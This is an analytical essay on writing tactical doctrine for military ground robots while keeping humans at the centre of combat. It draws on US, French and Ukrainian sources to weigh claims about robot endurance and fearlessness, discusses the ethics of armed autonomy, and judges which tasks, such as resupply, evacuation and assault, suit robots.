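# Writing Tactical Doctrine for Military Robots with Humans at the Centre of Combat

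## Tactical doctrine, military robots and the human role

Tactical doctrine is an army's agreed and taught guidance on how its units fight battles. A lieutenant learns from it how a platoon of about thirty soldiers usually crosses open ground under fire, and how to word the order to do so. Commanders may depart from doctrine if they have a reason.

Several armies are now writing such guidance for units that fight with ground robots, which are uncrewed land vehicles or walking machines that a soldier drives remotely or that partly drive themselves. The robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, scout, clear mines and sometimes shoot. Most of these armies also say that the robots will support human decisions, not replace them. An army can keep this promise of "humans at the centre" in one sense while breaking it in another.

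### Doctrine, law and manuals

The U.S. Army defines its doctrine as fundamental principles together with the tactics, techniques, procedures, terms and symbols that support them. Its *ADP 1-01 Doctrine Primer* (2019) says doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". The parts of doctrine differ in how much judgment they require. A tactic is an arrangement of forces, such as an advance with a guard ahead of the main body, and a commander adapts it to the ground and the enemy. Techniques leave similar room for judgment. In bounding overwatch, one group moves while another stands ready to cover it with fire, but the technique does not fix how far the group moves each time. Procedures leave no room for judgment, so soldiers send the nine-line radio request for medical evacuation in the same form every time.

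A commander may set aside a tactic but not the law of war, so any passage in a manual that restates the law is binding. The Army also treats as binding the boundaries and other control measures that keep units from firing on each other, which are important when robots move ahead of soldiers. Policy comes from a government or a ministry and limits what forces may do or own. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is an example. Regulations govern the army as an institution, and The Company Leader's *A Beginner's Guide to Army Doctrine* (2020) likens them to "right and left limits". A technical manual covers one piece of equipment. An operator, the soldier who drives or supervises a robot, uses it to learn how to charge the battery, while doctrine covers whether the robot should go round the corner before the rifle squad.

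People most often confuse doctrine with concepts. A concept is a proposal for fighting differently, usually five to fifteen years ahead, and an army tests it before adopting any of it. Doctrine is based on what units can do with the equipment they have. Much official writing about robots consists of concepts and strategies, including at least one document that an officer presented as doctrine.

U.S. doctrine has three tiers, from top to bottom: publications on principles, field manuals, and techniques publications, which the Army can revise fastest. Detailed advice on handling robots would mostly belong in the lowest tier. But publishing doctrine changes little by itself, and soldiers encounter it mainly in training. The U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems in combat* describes a three-week pilot course that officers and sergeants took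 at the base in February 2026. Students played an armour company commander defending with attached robots, discussed leadership and ethics in the third week, and finished with an exercise in which robots had to support an attack. Fletcher reported in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) that in October the Army added specialists who will advise commanders on using autonomous systems.

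A commander can keep an order short by using a term like "zone reconnaissance", because everyone has already learned what it involves. Robots need a similar vocabulary, and soldiers have to know it before the battle.

### Ground robots and how much they do alone

In *Robotique et guerres futures*, Tisseron (2012) cites the American writer Peter W. Singer, who defines a robot by four features: people built it, it has sensors, its programs determine a response to what the sensors detect, and it can carry out that response. Many military robots meet the third condition poorly because a soldier with a screen and a joystick determines the response, but armies still call them robots.

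*Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) lists the machines of the U.S. Army's experimental robotics platoon. The S-MET is a small vehicle for loads that infantry would otherwise carry. An electric wheeled transporter moves up to 500 pounds of supplies or casualties over rough ground and inside buildings. The platoon scouts with a four-legged "robotic dog" and the Throwbot, a small rolling robot that a soldier throws or a drone drops. The armed machine, ORIGIN, is an S-MET with extra equipment, typically a machine gun. Bomb disposal became routine for robots before most of these tasks did. Tisseron reports an estimate that 5,000 American robots destroyed 10,000 improvised bombs between 2003 and 2007.

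Under teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements or its weapon, usually while watching its camera feed. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task itself, such as driving a route, while a person watches and can step in. A fully autonomous robot would complete the task with nobody watching. These levels apply to each function rather than to the whole machine, so a vehicle may steer itself while a soldier aims and fires its gun.

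Most ground robots fielded in 2026 were still largely teleoperated. In the experimental platoon, soldiers steered the robot dog remotely, and each ORIGIN needed one soldier to drive it and another to fire. Col. Scott Shaw, who directed the Army's work on future manoeuvre forces, said in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) that one robot sometimes required two soldiers, and that the aim was for one soldier to control many robots.

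Self-driving was starting to come into use. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that an uncrewed vehicle, the Ripsaw M5, had cleared mines autonomously in a demonstration. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes soldiers at Fort Bragg testing uncrewed systems for breaching obstacles in August. In November, many American ground robots were still more complicated than the attritable ones Kyiv was buying, which were cheap enough to risk and sometimes lose, according to *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026).

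The case for autonomy comes from the needs of small units. Tisseron gives the example of French paratroopers whom the Taliban ambushed in Afghanistan's Uzbin valley in August 2008. A robot might have scouted the pass ahead of them or brought up ammunition, but once the shooting started, the platoon had neither the time nor the people to steer one. Tisseron concludes that a soldier must be able to give a robot a mission, turn to other work, receive its alerts, and take back control to identify a target and authorise fire. Under this supervised autonomy, a human still controls the weapon, and the platoon leader can use the robot somewhat like a single soldier or a three-person team.

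### Command, control and intent

Military writers pair "command" with "control", but the words have different meanings. In the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), command is the lawful authority that a commander holds over subordinates through rank or assignment. Only an individual person can command, not a headquarters, so by that definition software cannot command either, even if it gives good advice.

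Control is the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends. Orders and other information go out, reports come back, and the commander adjusts. The Army regards control as more science than art, because much of it rests on things that a staff can measure, such as rates of movement and the consumption of supplies. Computers fit in here far more easily than they do in command. (An operator also "controls" a robot, in the everyday sense of steering it, and the two uses are easy to mix up.)

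In mission command, the superior states the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate chooses how to act. The Army favours examples like Ulysses S. Grant's letter to William T. Sherman in April 1864. Grant asked Sherman to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and push as far as possible into enemy country, but expressly declined to lay down a plan of campaign. The practical argument for this style is that no one person has the knowledge or time to make every decision in a battle, and the subordinate on the spot often sees more than the superior does.

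The arrangement depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, and the Army considers anything longer than a brief paragraph probably too long. The intent is useful when the plan collapses, as in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever Axis positions they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks, and German commanders badly overestimated their numbers. People disagree about whether anyone can give a machine this kind of order.

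Under the manual, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and they answer for what their subordinates do. Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use that authority. A robot cannot answer to anybody, so handing it a task leaves all the responsibility with people.

### What "humans at the centre" can mean

Gen. James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command, the U.S. Army's modernisation headquarters, did more than most to spread the idea that machines should leave people at the centre of combat. His remarks contain three separate claims.

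One claim is that people decide on the use of force. In Army Times' *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023), Rainey wanted to free soldiers for "ethical decision-making in combat" and added, "We're never going to offload that on a robot." An observer can check this claim by looking at who identifies the target and who releases the weapon.

Humans can also be at the centre of combat in the sense that robots serve a commander's plan. According to the military communications association AFCEA, Rainey told an audience that the Army must aid commanders' decisions, not try to make them, and that no computer would learn the art of command. In this sense, the person at the trigger matters less than the person who chose the objective, the timing and the risk. The experimental platoon met this standard because its leader placed the robots on guidance from the battalion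 or company commander whom the platoon supported.

The remaining claim, about who takes and holds ground, is that soldiers stay the core of the fighting unit. In the same remarks, Rainey called it "misguided" to pursue robots as replacements for soldiers. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) quotes two writers on the war in Ukraine, David Kirichenko and a co-author named Xen, who say more bluntly that infantry wins wars and that robots go to the enemy first to protect the infantry.

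Humans can command an army and serve in it without deciding on each shot its robots fire. South Korea, for example, deployed a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, on its border with the North, and Tisseron says it can select targets and open fire by itself. A commander decides where such a gun stands and what it guards, and soldiers still make up the army around it, but if they switch on the automatic mode, no person decides on the individual shot.

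If a captain planned an attack using only remotely driven vehicles, with an operator controlling every gun, people would make every decision to shoot, but no infantry would take part in the assault. If the captain of a conventional rifle company approved a software-generated attack plan without studying it, soldiers would do all the fighting and shooting, but the captain would no longer be commanding in any useful sense. Teleoperation can even weaken the infantry it is meant to protect, since at two soldiers per robot, a company that wants ten robots must find twenty operators, perhaps from its own rifle squads.

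This is why the slogan that machines will not replace humans settles so little. Rainey repeated it in the U.S. Army's *Army Futures Command general lays out continuous transformation plan* (2024). It mostly concerns the make-up of units, so an army could honour it and still let a robot choose its own targets. Even when applied to the make-up of units, the slogan is ambiguous. The Washington Times described the Army's robots as "designed to replace soldiers in the most dangerous battlefield situations", which contradicts the slogan only if "replace" means removing soldiers from the unit, rather than putting a robot in the place of the soldier who walks in front.

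### From the French study of 2001 to the white paper of 2026

Remote-controlled ground weapons are older than the debate about doctrine for them. Germany used the Goliath, a small remote-controlled demolition vehicle, in the Second World War, and armies have had remotely operated tanks since the 1970s. CREDAT's *La robotisation de l'espace de bataille* (2001), a 49-page study from the French army's doctrine centre, covered the use of robots in the battlespace as a whole. By Tisseron's account, the U.S. Army's V Corps entered Iraq in 2003 with no ground robots. Within five years American forces had 12,000 there, mostly small machines for reconnaissance and for dealing with bombs.

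Congress had aimed much higher, with a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles should be uncrewed by 2015. But the Pentagon cancelled the Army's large modernisation programme, Future Combat Systems, in 2009 and dropped its robotic vehicles for transport and mine clearance. By early 2011 the only ground robots left in the successor programme were small and unarmed. Writing doctrine for military robots probably did not seem urgent when they kept being cut from the budget.

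In April 2015 Lt. Col. Matt Dooley, who headed the lethality branch of an Army planning centre, announced that new robotics doctrine would appear the following January. Vergun (2015) noted in *Lethality expert* that the Army then had no manual solely on robotics, only references in an appendix to its operating concept. Dooley called war essentially a human endeavour and promised that the soldier would remain the "trigger-puller". Vergun also described Directive 3000.09 as prohibiting robots from using lethal force. This overstates the directive, because the sentence quoted in support allows supervised autonomous weapons to engage targets other than people.

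The U.S. Army's *RAS Strategy* (2016), on robotic and autonomous systems, missed the January date. It was still marked "draft and predecisional" on 30 September 2016, and briefing slides from the U.S. Army (2024) date the final version to March 2017. It was also a different kind of document from the one that Dooley's word "doctrine" suggests. A strategy of this sort guides research and purchases, and offers little help to a platoon leader who has to take a hill with a robot.

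The Army returned to the subject through experiment, setting up its robotics platoon in September 2023. According to Young and Winstead, senior leaders said that machines will not replace humans, though the right mix of the two can improve a unit, and that robots rather than soldiers should make first contact with the enemy. When Young and Winstead wrote their article, the Army was still working out its policy on armed drones for lower-level units.

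A March 2026 white paper by Lt. Col. James Chaney finds that current doctrine does not adequately cover ground robots. The paper is one officer's draft for comment, so it lacks the authority of an approved manual, and its proposals need testing. Its general finding is easier to accept, because the Army had promised doctrine but produced a strategy, and a leaders' course was still a pilot in 2026. Closing the gap will be slow. According to the U.S. Army primer, the force takes one to three years to fully understand a major change in doctrine, and the change often takes up to five years to spread through the force. A manual approved in 2027 might therefore not change how every platoon works until 2032, when the robots it was written for will probably be out of date.

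## Testing the claim that machines do not tire or fear

Major Kenneth Rose of the U.S. Army's Training and Doctrine Command made a case for military robots that people still quote. "Machines don't get tired," he said. He added that they do not close their eyes, hide under trees when it rains or talk to their friends, whereas a human guard's attention to detail drops sharply within half an hour. He also said, "Machines know no fear." The quotations come from "Robot soldiers", a page that BBC News published on 12 April 2002 in the teachers' section of its children's news service. The page contains no test results and predates any use of armed ground robots in Iraq.

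Officials and journalists have repeated the claim ever since. In January 2005, the Associated Press (2005) reported that the Army was preparing to send 18 machine-gun robots called SWORDS to Iraq that spring, and that military officials said robots need no training, food or clothing. *Will the human disappear in future warfare?*, a 2011 speech by the retired Dutch marine general Kees Homan, dates their arrival to 2007. *Army's Robotics Rodeo Tests Newest Gear* (Tobe, 2010) described machines that do not panic under fire and are never distracted. *Enabling Soldiers with Robots*, a student paper Col. Mark Kneram wrote for the U.S. Army War College in 2012, added that robots do not get hungry or angry. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post from September 2026, gives the current Ukrainian version of the claim, that a robot needs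 no water and no logs for a shelter because it is "a hunk of iron sent to do the job".

These statements combine several claims: that a robot's attention never lapses, that it can keep going longer than a soldier, that danger does not deter it, and that it aims as well under fire as on a range. A doctrine writer has to consider them separately, because each would justify a different use. A robot that runs for only three hours would make a poor sentry, but it could still make a good scout if danger does not deter it.

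### What fear does to soldiers under fire

Gérard de Boisboissel's article *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé* (2022) explains why fearlessness would matter so much. It applies to robots the findings of Michel Goya's study of how soldiers behave under fire. The French army's doctrine centre put that study online in 2006, when Goya was a lieutenant colonel, and it is compulsory reading for officer cadets at the Saint-Cyr military academy. De Boisboissel is a research engineer at the academy, but his article carries a notice that it is not an official position of the French army. The article reports no experiment, and de Boisboissel says that a study of soldiers under fire with and without robots would be a great help.

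Goya found that soldiers in heavy fighting often shoot fast without aiming, because aiming carefully exposes them, and that nervousness makes their shooting even worse. De Boisboissel writes that a weapon's usefulness is inversely proportional to the danger of using it, though this is a rule of thumb. A rifle that hits a target at 300 metres on a range is much less useful to someone who must raise their head above a wall to fire it. Inaccurate fire is mostly wasted, unless it is meant to keep the enemy under cover.

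Fear can also stop people from acting at all. Under fire, soldiers bunch together and cling to the last clear order they heard, and many wait for somebody else to move first. They recover mainly through their leader's voice and the presence of the group.

De Boisboissel thinks a robot could help most here. A commander can send it forward to draw fire, giving the soldiers behind it room to move. A line of robots could take the first shock of an attack and lose only equipment, much as French infantry advanced behind FT-17 tanks in 1918. In Army News Service's *Eliminating the First Contact* (2016), Bob Sadowski, then the U.S. Army's chief roboticist, similarly wanted the robot to be the "bullet catcher" and pointed out that it could also pinpoint the source of the shots.

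De Boisboissel is less hopeful about morale. A robot adds nothing to group spirit and may weaken it. In a disorderly retreat, soldiers might leave their own protection to the machines, which would make the retreat worse. Soldiers will trust a teleoperated robot if they know its operator is a comrade in the same fight, but much less if the operator is too far away to be in danger, so the robot's own lack of fear does little to reassure them.

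### Attention and aim

Rose was right that a camera works as well in the tenth hour of a watch as in the first. But someone has to notice a man crawling along a ditch and realise that he matters. With a teleoperated robot, that person is the operator, whose attention presumably fades after half an hour like any guard's. The operator is dry and fairly safe, though, and can hand over to a colleague without either of them crossing open ground. This is an advantage if the unit has enough operators to work in shifts.

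Software can do some of the watching. The robots Tobe described could automatically detect even the smallest motion. But in a wood on a windy day nearly everything moves, and after enough false alarms a tired operator may stop checking. De Boisboissel also warns of a "tunnel effect", in which people become so absorbed in steering the robot or reading its data that they lose track of the battle around them.

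The claim about steady aim is partly true too. A gun on a motorised mount does not tremble, and the person firing it can stay behind cover. De Boisboissel expects robots to shoot more precisely than people, with a soldier identifying the target and authorising the shot. Homan said SWORDS could hit a bull's-eye at 2,000 metres. But soldiers also shoot well on ranges, so the useful comparison would be hits per round in combat, and Homan gave no figures for that.

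Remote shooting also takes skill. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a Ukrainian company of armed ground robots under the call sign "Makar", told Liuksikov (2025), in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, that it is hard to train a machine gunner and harder to train one to work remotely through a turret whose software has its own quirks. The robot's advantage in aiming therefore comes largely from the operator's distance from danger, and a badly trained operator will lose that advantage.

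Much of the effect of a robot's gun depends on enemy fear. A Ukrainian named Poritskyi told Ukrainska Pravda (2026) that enemy soldiers who hear a heavy machine gun assume armour is nearby, since nobody could carry a 50-kilogram gun. Ukrainians intercepted a report of large armoured vehicles when only one camouflaged robot was firing.

Suppressive fire works only against people. A near miss can pin down a squad, but it does nothing to a robot whose operator is several kilometres away. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska says people expect a first encounter between Ukrainian and Russian ground robots. Once both sides send robots forward, soldiers who have learned to suppress an enemy with bursts of fire will have to hit the robot or cut its link to the operator instead.

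### Endurance and the 45-day position

The most widely reported evidence of a robot's endurance comes from Zinkevych's company, NC13, part of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade. In late 2025 the unit said that one armed robot, a tracked Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy Browning machine gun, had held a position for 45 days in place of infantry. *Our terminator* (2025), published by the Ukrainian military's news agency ArmyInform, gives the official account that the operators worked from a secure shelter, the enemy failed to infiltrate or seize the position, and the unit lost nobody.

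Zinkevych comes closest to being a first-hand source. "Only the UGV [uncrewed ground vehicle] system was present at the position," he said in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*. But every two days the robot left the position and went to a crew sheltering about 4 kilometres from the line of contact. The crew serviced the gun, reloaded it and recharged the battery, which took about four hours. The company later cut this to two hours by buying extra battery packs with its own money.

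On that schedule the robot left its post about 22 times. It spent between 44 and 88 hours being serviced, or 4 to 8 per cent of the 45 days, and this may not include the drive there and back. A single soldier would need far more rest, but a squad can sleep in turns without leaving its trench. When a lone robot leaves, something else has to cover the position. Neither Business Insider nor Washington Technology reported what did so while the robot was away.

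Ammunition probably limited the robot more than the need for rest did. The robot carries 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. A Browning of this type fires roughly 500 rounds a minute, so 300 would last just over half a minute of continuous fire. If the crew reloaded only every second day, the gun had an average of 150 rounds a day, enough for short bursts at small groups crossing a road but probably not for stopping a large and determined attack. A spokesperson for the corps told Washington Technology that there is never enough battery charge or ammunition.

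The robot also had help from drones, which, according to the spokesperson, watched the area continuously from above and reported any movement. Once they had confirmed a threat, an operator about 10 kilometres away received the signal and fired the robot's gun. So the drones and the people reading their images did much of the watching that a sentry would do.

The accounts disagree on several points. Khomenko, in *Ukraine's Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month*, wrote that the operator activated the robot each morning and sent it to the front for the day, which suggests that it did not stay out every night. Khomenko and the corps spokesperson describe a single intersection, but Zinkevych told Business Insider that the robot worked at several positions, moving whenever a local command post asked for it.

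Even the date is uncertain. Business Insider puts the mission in December 2025, but Zinkevych had already described it by mid-November. The spokesperson said it took place in the summer, but Zinkevych's company was created only in September, so early autumn fits best.

All of this information comes from the unit, its corps or DevDroid, the manufacturer. NC13 was raising money from the public, and DevDroid was selling the robot for $26,000 to $29,000, so both had reason to present it favourably. Neither Business Insider nor Washington Technology reports how many Russians attacked or how often.

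I would still take the central claim seriously, in a weaker form than the headlines gave it.

For about six weeks, no Ukrainian infantryman had to hold one of the most dangerous positions on that stretch of front, which is valuable even if the robot was withdrawn at night. A commander who wants to repeat this result should plan for a second robot, or for soldiers close enough to step in, when the first is away.

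One supply robot in Ukraine was also far from running continuously. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* quotes a Ukrainian soldier who said that his unit used one Termit robot for 18 trips in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move. That is about five hours a trip, or three hours a day on average. The figures do not show whether the battery, repairs, enemy drones or lack of need set the limit.

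People keep these machines working. *Master Technician, UGV Repair*, a job advertisement from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, is for someone to diagnose faults, repair the robots and prepare them for their tasks. Another unit is building a robot just to retrieve other robots that are stuck or hit, according to Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*. Rose's machines did not shelter from the rain, but Zinkevych told Liuksikov that some robots suit dry weather and others wet, and that units have to cope with the resulting "zoo" of machines. The officials of 2005 said that robots need no training, but NC13's course for the people who operate them lasts a month and a half.

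A robot that does not tire can still slow down a tired platoon. De Boisboissel noticed that in demonstrations the infantry often moved at the robot's pace. Soldiers kept turning round to see whether it was following, helped it past streams and woods, and waited for it to get into position before starting the next phase.

### Replacing fear with rules

The claim that danger does not deter a robot holds up best. Khomenko mentions a Ukrainian supply robot, the Ravlyk, that came under artillery fire and took three hits from first-person-view drones. A human driver would have had good reason to turn back, but the Ravlyk completed its delivery on backup systems.

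But turning back is sometimes the right decision, and fear helps prompt it. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a night course that exposes American infantry trainees to direct fire, because the fear it instils teaches them to avoid getting shot. De Boisboissel likewise notes that stress protects people from threats. It can sharpen their senses and speed up their decisions, although fear can then freeze them.

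Frightened soldiers do many useful things without orders. They drop when a shot passes, keep off the skyline, stop at the edge of a village that seems too quiet, and tell the sergeant that something is wrong. A robot does none of this unless a programmer builds it in or an operator commands it, and it cannot refuse a reckless order. The operator may not give those commands, because someone in a shelter 10 kilometres away is not frightened in the same way.

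Doctrine therefore has to put some of this caution into rules. De Boisboissel suggests that if a robot is automatically following a soldier who suddenly drops into a ditch, it should stop and then reverse by itself to an earlier position, out of the enemy's fire. A platoon could add simple rules of its own, such as requiring the operator to halt before any open crossing until the far side has been checked by drone, and to turn back while the battery still has enough charge for the return trip and a detour.

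The right amount of caution depends on the task. A robot carrying a wounded soldier should turn away from fire, but a scout sent to find a machine gun by drawing its fire would be useless if it fled at the first shot. The robot's price is also a poor guide to the risk, because a cheap machine that blunders forward can reveal the platoon's position and start a fight the platoon leader did not want.

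Soldiers may also misread a robot's steady progress. De Boisboissel expects them to match its pace because they will reason that it is advancing on the commander's order and that they should follow. A human scout who hesitates warns everyone behind, but a robot may drive past an ambush without slowing down. Soldiers need to learn in training that a robot's steady advance does not mean the road is safe.

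### Whether a fearless machine would hold its fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that a robot's lack of fear could help it act more ethically than a soldier. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier may shoot early, because waiting for proof of an attack could be fatal. A robot has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire for longer, at the risk of being destroyed.

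According to Homan's speech, Arkin also argued that a machine could be free of the anger and frustration that cloud soldiers' judgment, and that it could combine information from more sources before using force. Arkin cited a 2006 report from the U.S. Surgeon General's Office, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. The Army was funding his design of an "ethical governor", a program to block any use of force that would break the law of war or the rules of engagement.

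The point about self-protection is good, but it applies equally to teleoperation. An operator in a distant shelter has no more need to shoot early than a computer does, so an army can gain the extra time and still leave the decision to fire to a person. The gain also disappears when the robot is protecting somebody. If the car carries a bomb and there are soldiers behind the robot, waiting puts their lives at risk. The extra time also leads to restraint only if a commander chooses to use it that way. Zinkevych's robot was there to suppress Russian movement, which is a different order from holding fire until sure.

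Homan worries that distance can make people more willing to kill, and quotes a young drone pilot who compared the work to a video game. One remark does not show how common the attitude is, and the drone pilots Homan had in mind worked thousands of miles from any battlefield. NC13's operators are much closer to the front and belong to the same brigade as the infantry they support. Reuters found that their command centre felt like a gaming club, which is weak evidence about how they decide when to shoot.

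Critics of Arkin reply that restraint takes judgment as well as time. Homan reports their objection that a machine could not reliably tell a bus full of enemy soldiers from one full of schoolchildren. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2011, which weakens this example, but context is harder to interpret. A man running towards a trench with a rifle may be attacking, fleeing or trying to surrender, and soldiers often judge which from what happened in the previous hour. Holding fire for another ten seconds helps only if whoever controls the weapon can use that time to understand the situation. Kryzhanivska raises a similar concern about Ukraine, where children and elderly people still live in places where the army is fighting. She told Washington Technology that letting ground robots decide to kill there would be very dangerous.

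Another reply is that soldiers sometimes spare people out of pity. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote of an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because the sight of him holding up his trousers made the man look like a fellow creature. The man was a lawful target, so a program that blocks only unlawful force would have allowed the shot.

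But a machine without pity would also lack panic and the desire for revenge, which have led soldiers to kill many people the law protects. Nobody has good figures for how many lives are saved or lost because of each of these emotions. Teleoperation avoids part of the dilemma because the operator is out of danger but can still feel pity if the camera shows enough of the person in front of the gun. The deputy commander of the unit NC13 says at least two soldiers have surrendered to its robots.

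## Choosing which tasks to give to robots

A commander can send a robot almost anywhere because a robot feels no fear, but commanders still need doctrine on which tasks are worth giving it. They can sort tasks by how much danger the robot would remove from people, how predictable the route and actions are, how much judgement the task needs on the spot, and how serious the consequences of failure would be.

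Lesia Bidochko (2026), a researcher on Ukraine's drone economy, reaches a similar rule in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. Bidochko writes that ground robots perform best on "repeatable missions with known routes and bounded decisions", such as resupply, evacuation and minelaying. A bounded decision has only a few possible answers, for example whether to stop at a crater or go round it.

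On a front that drones watch constantly, like Ukraine's, rough answers for six common tasks might look like this:

| Task | Danger removed from people | Predictability | Judgement needed on the spot | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resupply | High, and repeated daily | High | Low | Low for one load, high if deliveries stop |
| Casualty evacuation | High for stretcher teams | Fairly high | Moderate | Possibly the casualty's life |
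| Minelaying | High | High | Low, if planned beforehand | Mines in the wrong place |
| Reconnaissance | High | Low | High | Soldiers walk into an ambush |
| Guard duty | High | High until someone approaches | Low, then suddenly high | A gap in the line, or a wrongful shot |
| Assault | Very high | Low | High | A failed attack |

### Applying the questions

Resupply is the easiest task to give to robots. Lorries unload well behind the Ukrainian front, and the supplies go forward by pickup, then by motorcycle or all-terrain vehicle, and finally on soldiers' backs. Robots take over the last and most exposed part of the journey. A soldier carries about 20 kilograms, according to Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade revolutionizes logistics* (2025), while the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) gives a robot's load as 200 to 300 kilograms. One robot trip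 can therefore replace ten to fifteen trips on foot.

Losing one load of water matters little if another robot can bring more the next night, but a long interruption is much worse. LB.ua's *If there’s a chance to replenish supplies at positions* (2026) reports that soldiers of Ukraine's 14th Mechanised Brigade repeatedly went without food and water near Kupyansk after Russian strikes on river crossings disrupted supply, and that the brigade's command hid the problem. A unit that relies on robots needs another way to deliver supplies, such as the heavy aerial drones that already bring almost everything to some forward positions.

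Evacuation uses much the same roads as resupply, in the other direction, but the robot is carrying a person, who cannot be replaced. The robot also cannot lift a casualty or tighten a tourniquet. Euromaidan Press reported one case in which soldiers first had to carry a comrade by stretcher, under fire, to a place the robot could reach. Militarnyi's *After 275 Days on Position, Soldier Evacuated from Vovchansk by Ground Drone* describes another in which a robot got stuck in a snow-covered crater and soldiers from a nearby mortar unit came out to push it free.

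A robot's failure can put more people in danger. On 15 August 2026, a Russian drone disabled a robot just as two badly wounded soldiers were ready to leave on it. Their company commander, Vladyslav Polskyi, drove out in a pickup truck and rescued both, according to the President of Ukraine's 2026 announcement, *The President Awarded the Title of Hero of Ukraine to Vladyslav Polskyi*. An evacuation plan should therefore settle beforehand who, if anyone, will go when the robot fails, because otherwise an officer may have to decide alone in a few seconds.

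Minelaying suits robots because an officer can make most of the decisions before the machine leaves, including where each mine goes. Jorge Rivero, a retired bomb disposal technician writing for the Modern War Institute, adds that ground robots can carry far more explosive than a small aerial drone. But if the robot breaks down or drops its mines early, they may end up on a track that the unit's own soldiers use. The operator therefore has to record where every mine actually went, not just its planned position.

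Reconnaissance is harder to judge. Losing a robot in an ambush is a minor loss, but if the robot misses the ambush, a platoon may follow it and soldiers may die. Aerial drones are also faster than ground robots and need no road. In the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* (2026), Vladyslav Urubkov of Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian foundation that supports the army, sees a place for ground robots under cover, in dense terrain and where flying drones are too exposed. A robot will probably do best with a narrow order, such as finding out whether a culvert is blocked. A broad order such as "See what is in the wood" leaves the operator to work out what matters from a poor picture.

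Guard duty hardly involves a route, and for most of the watch nothing happens. When someone approaches, however, somebody has to decide whether that person is an attacker, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. A commander can assign the watch to the robot and leave this decision to the operator. Someone also has to cover the position while the robot is away, as the 45-day defence showed.

Few tasks kill more soldiers than assault, so on danger alone it would be the first to give to robots. But the enemy changes the situation from minute to minute, and Bidochko thinks robots need greater autonomy and more resilient communications to carry out an assault. Ukraine is already trying it. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that the robots attacked in the autumn of 2026 and were defeated by Russian drones.

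### What Ukrainian units use robots for

Ukrainian practice mostly matches these answers. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. Monthly deliveries by the brigade's robots grew from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. Bidochko takes both figures from an interview that the brigade's Viktor Pavlov, call sign "Stark", gave to the Ukrainian technology site DOU. Pavlov commands a robot platoon and founded a school for operators, so he knows the work well but has an interest in its success.

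At 250 kilograms a trip, 300 tons would take about 1,200 robot trips a month. Soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each would need 15,000 walks.

The brigade is not typical. The Insider quotes Major Volodymyr Rovensky, an officer at the army's command, who put logistics and evacuation at 47 per cent of all robot missions and engineering at about 25 per cent, with combat and special tasks making up the rest. Pavlov's figures leave only about 3 per cent for engineering and everything else. Units have different needs and may also classify missions differently. But one of the most experienced brigades seems to use robots very little for minelaying, even though the task looks well suited to them in theory.

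These shares also depend on how often each task comes up. Every position needs water every day, while a company may attack once in several weeks, so robots would spend most of their time on supply even if they were excellent at assault. Comparing aerial drones and ground robots on the same task gives better evidence. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces told Janes (2026) that aerial drones carried out more than 70 per cent of successfully launched assault missions, and that ground robots made only "a very small portion" of the lethal attacks.

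Bidochko reports that ground robots had performed more than 100,000 frontline missions across Ukraine by 20 August 2026. The figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), whose monthly counts since 1 January add up to 101,992, or about one mission every three and a quarter minutes. The count covers only logistics and evacuation, so it does not measure how often robots fight. The total had reached 203,019 by the end of November, including 31,769 missions that month, according to Ukrinform's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси цього року вже виконали понад 200 тисяч завдань* (2026).

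Bidochko also writes that the number of units employing ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. But in Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, had given these figures for units *reporting* completed missions. These missions earn units points they can exchange for robots, drones and other equipment, so some of the 113 additional units may have been using robots before they began reporting missions. The growth is still real. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, verify the missions, and the ministry had contracted for more than 22,000 robots by August, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025.

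The ministry says a robot took the place of people on each mission. This is true of many supply runs, but soldiers would never have attempted some of the other trips on foot, so the mission count is a poor measure of how many dangerous journeys people have avoided.

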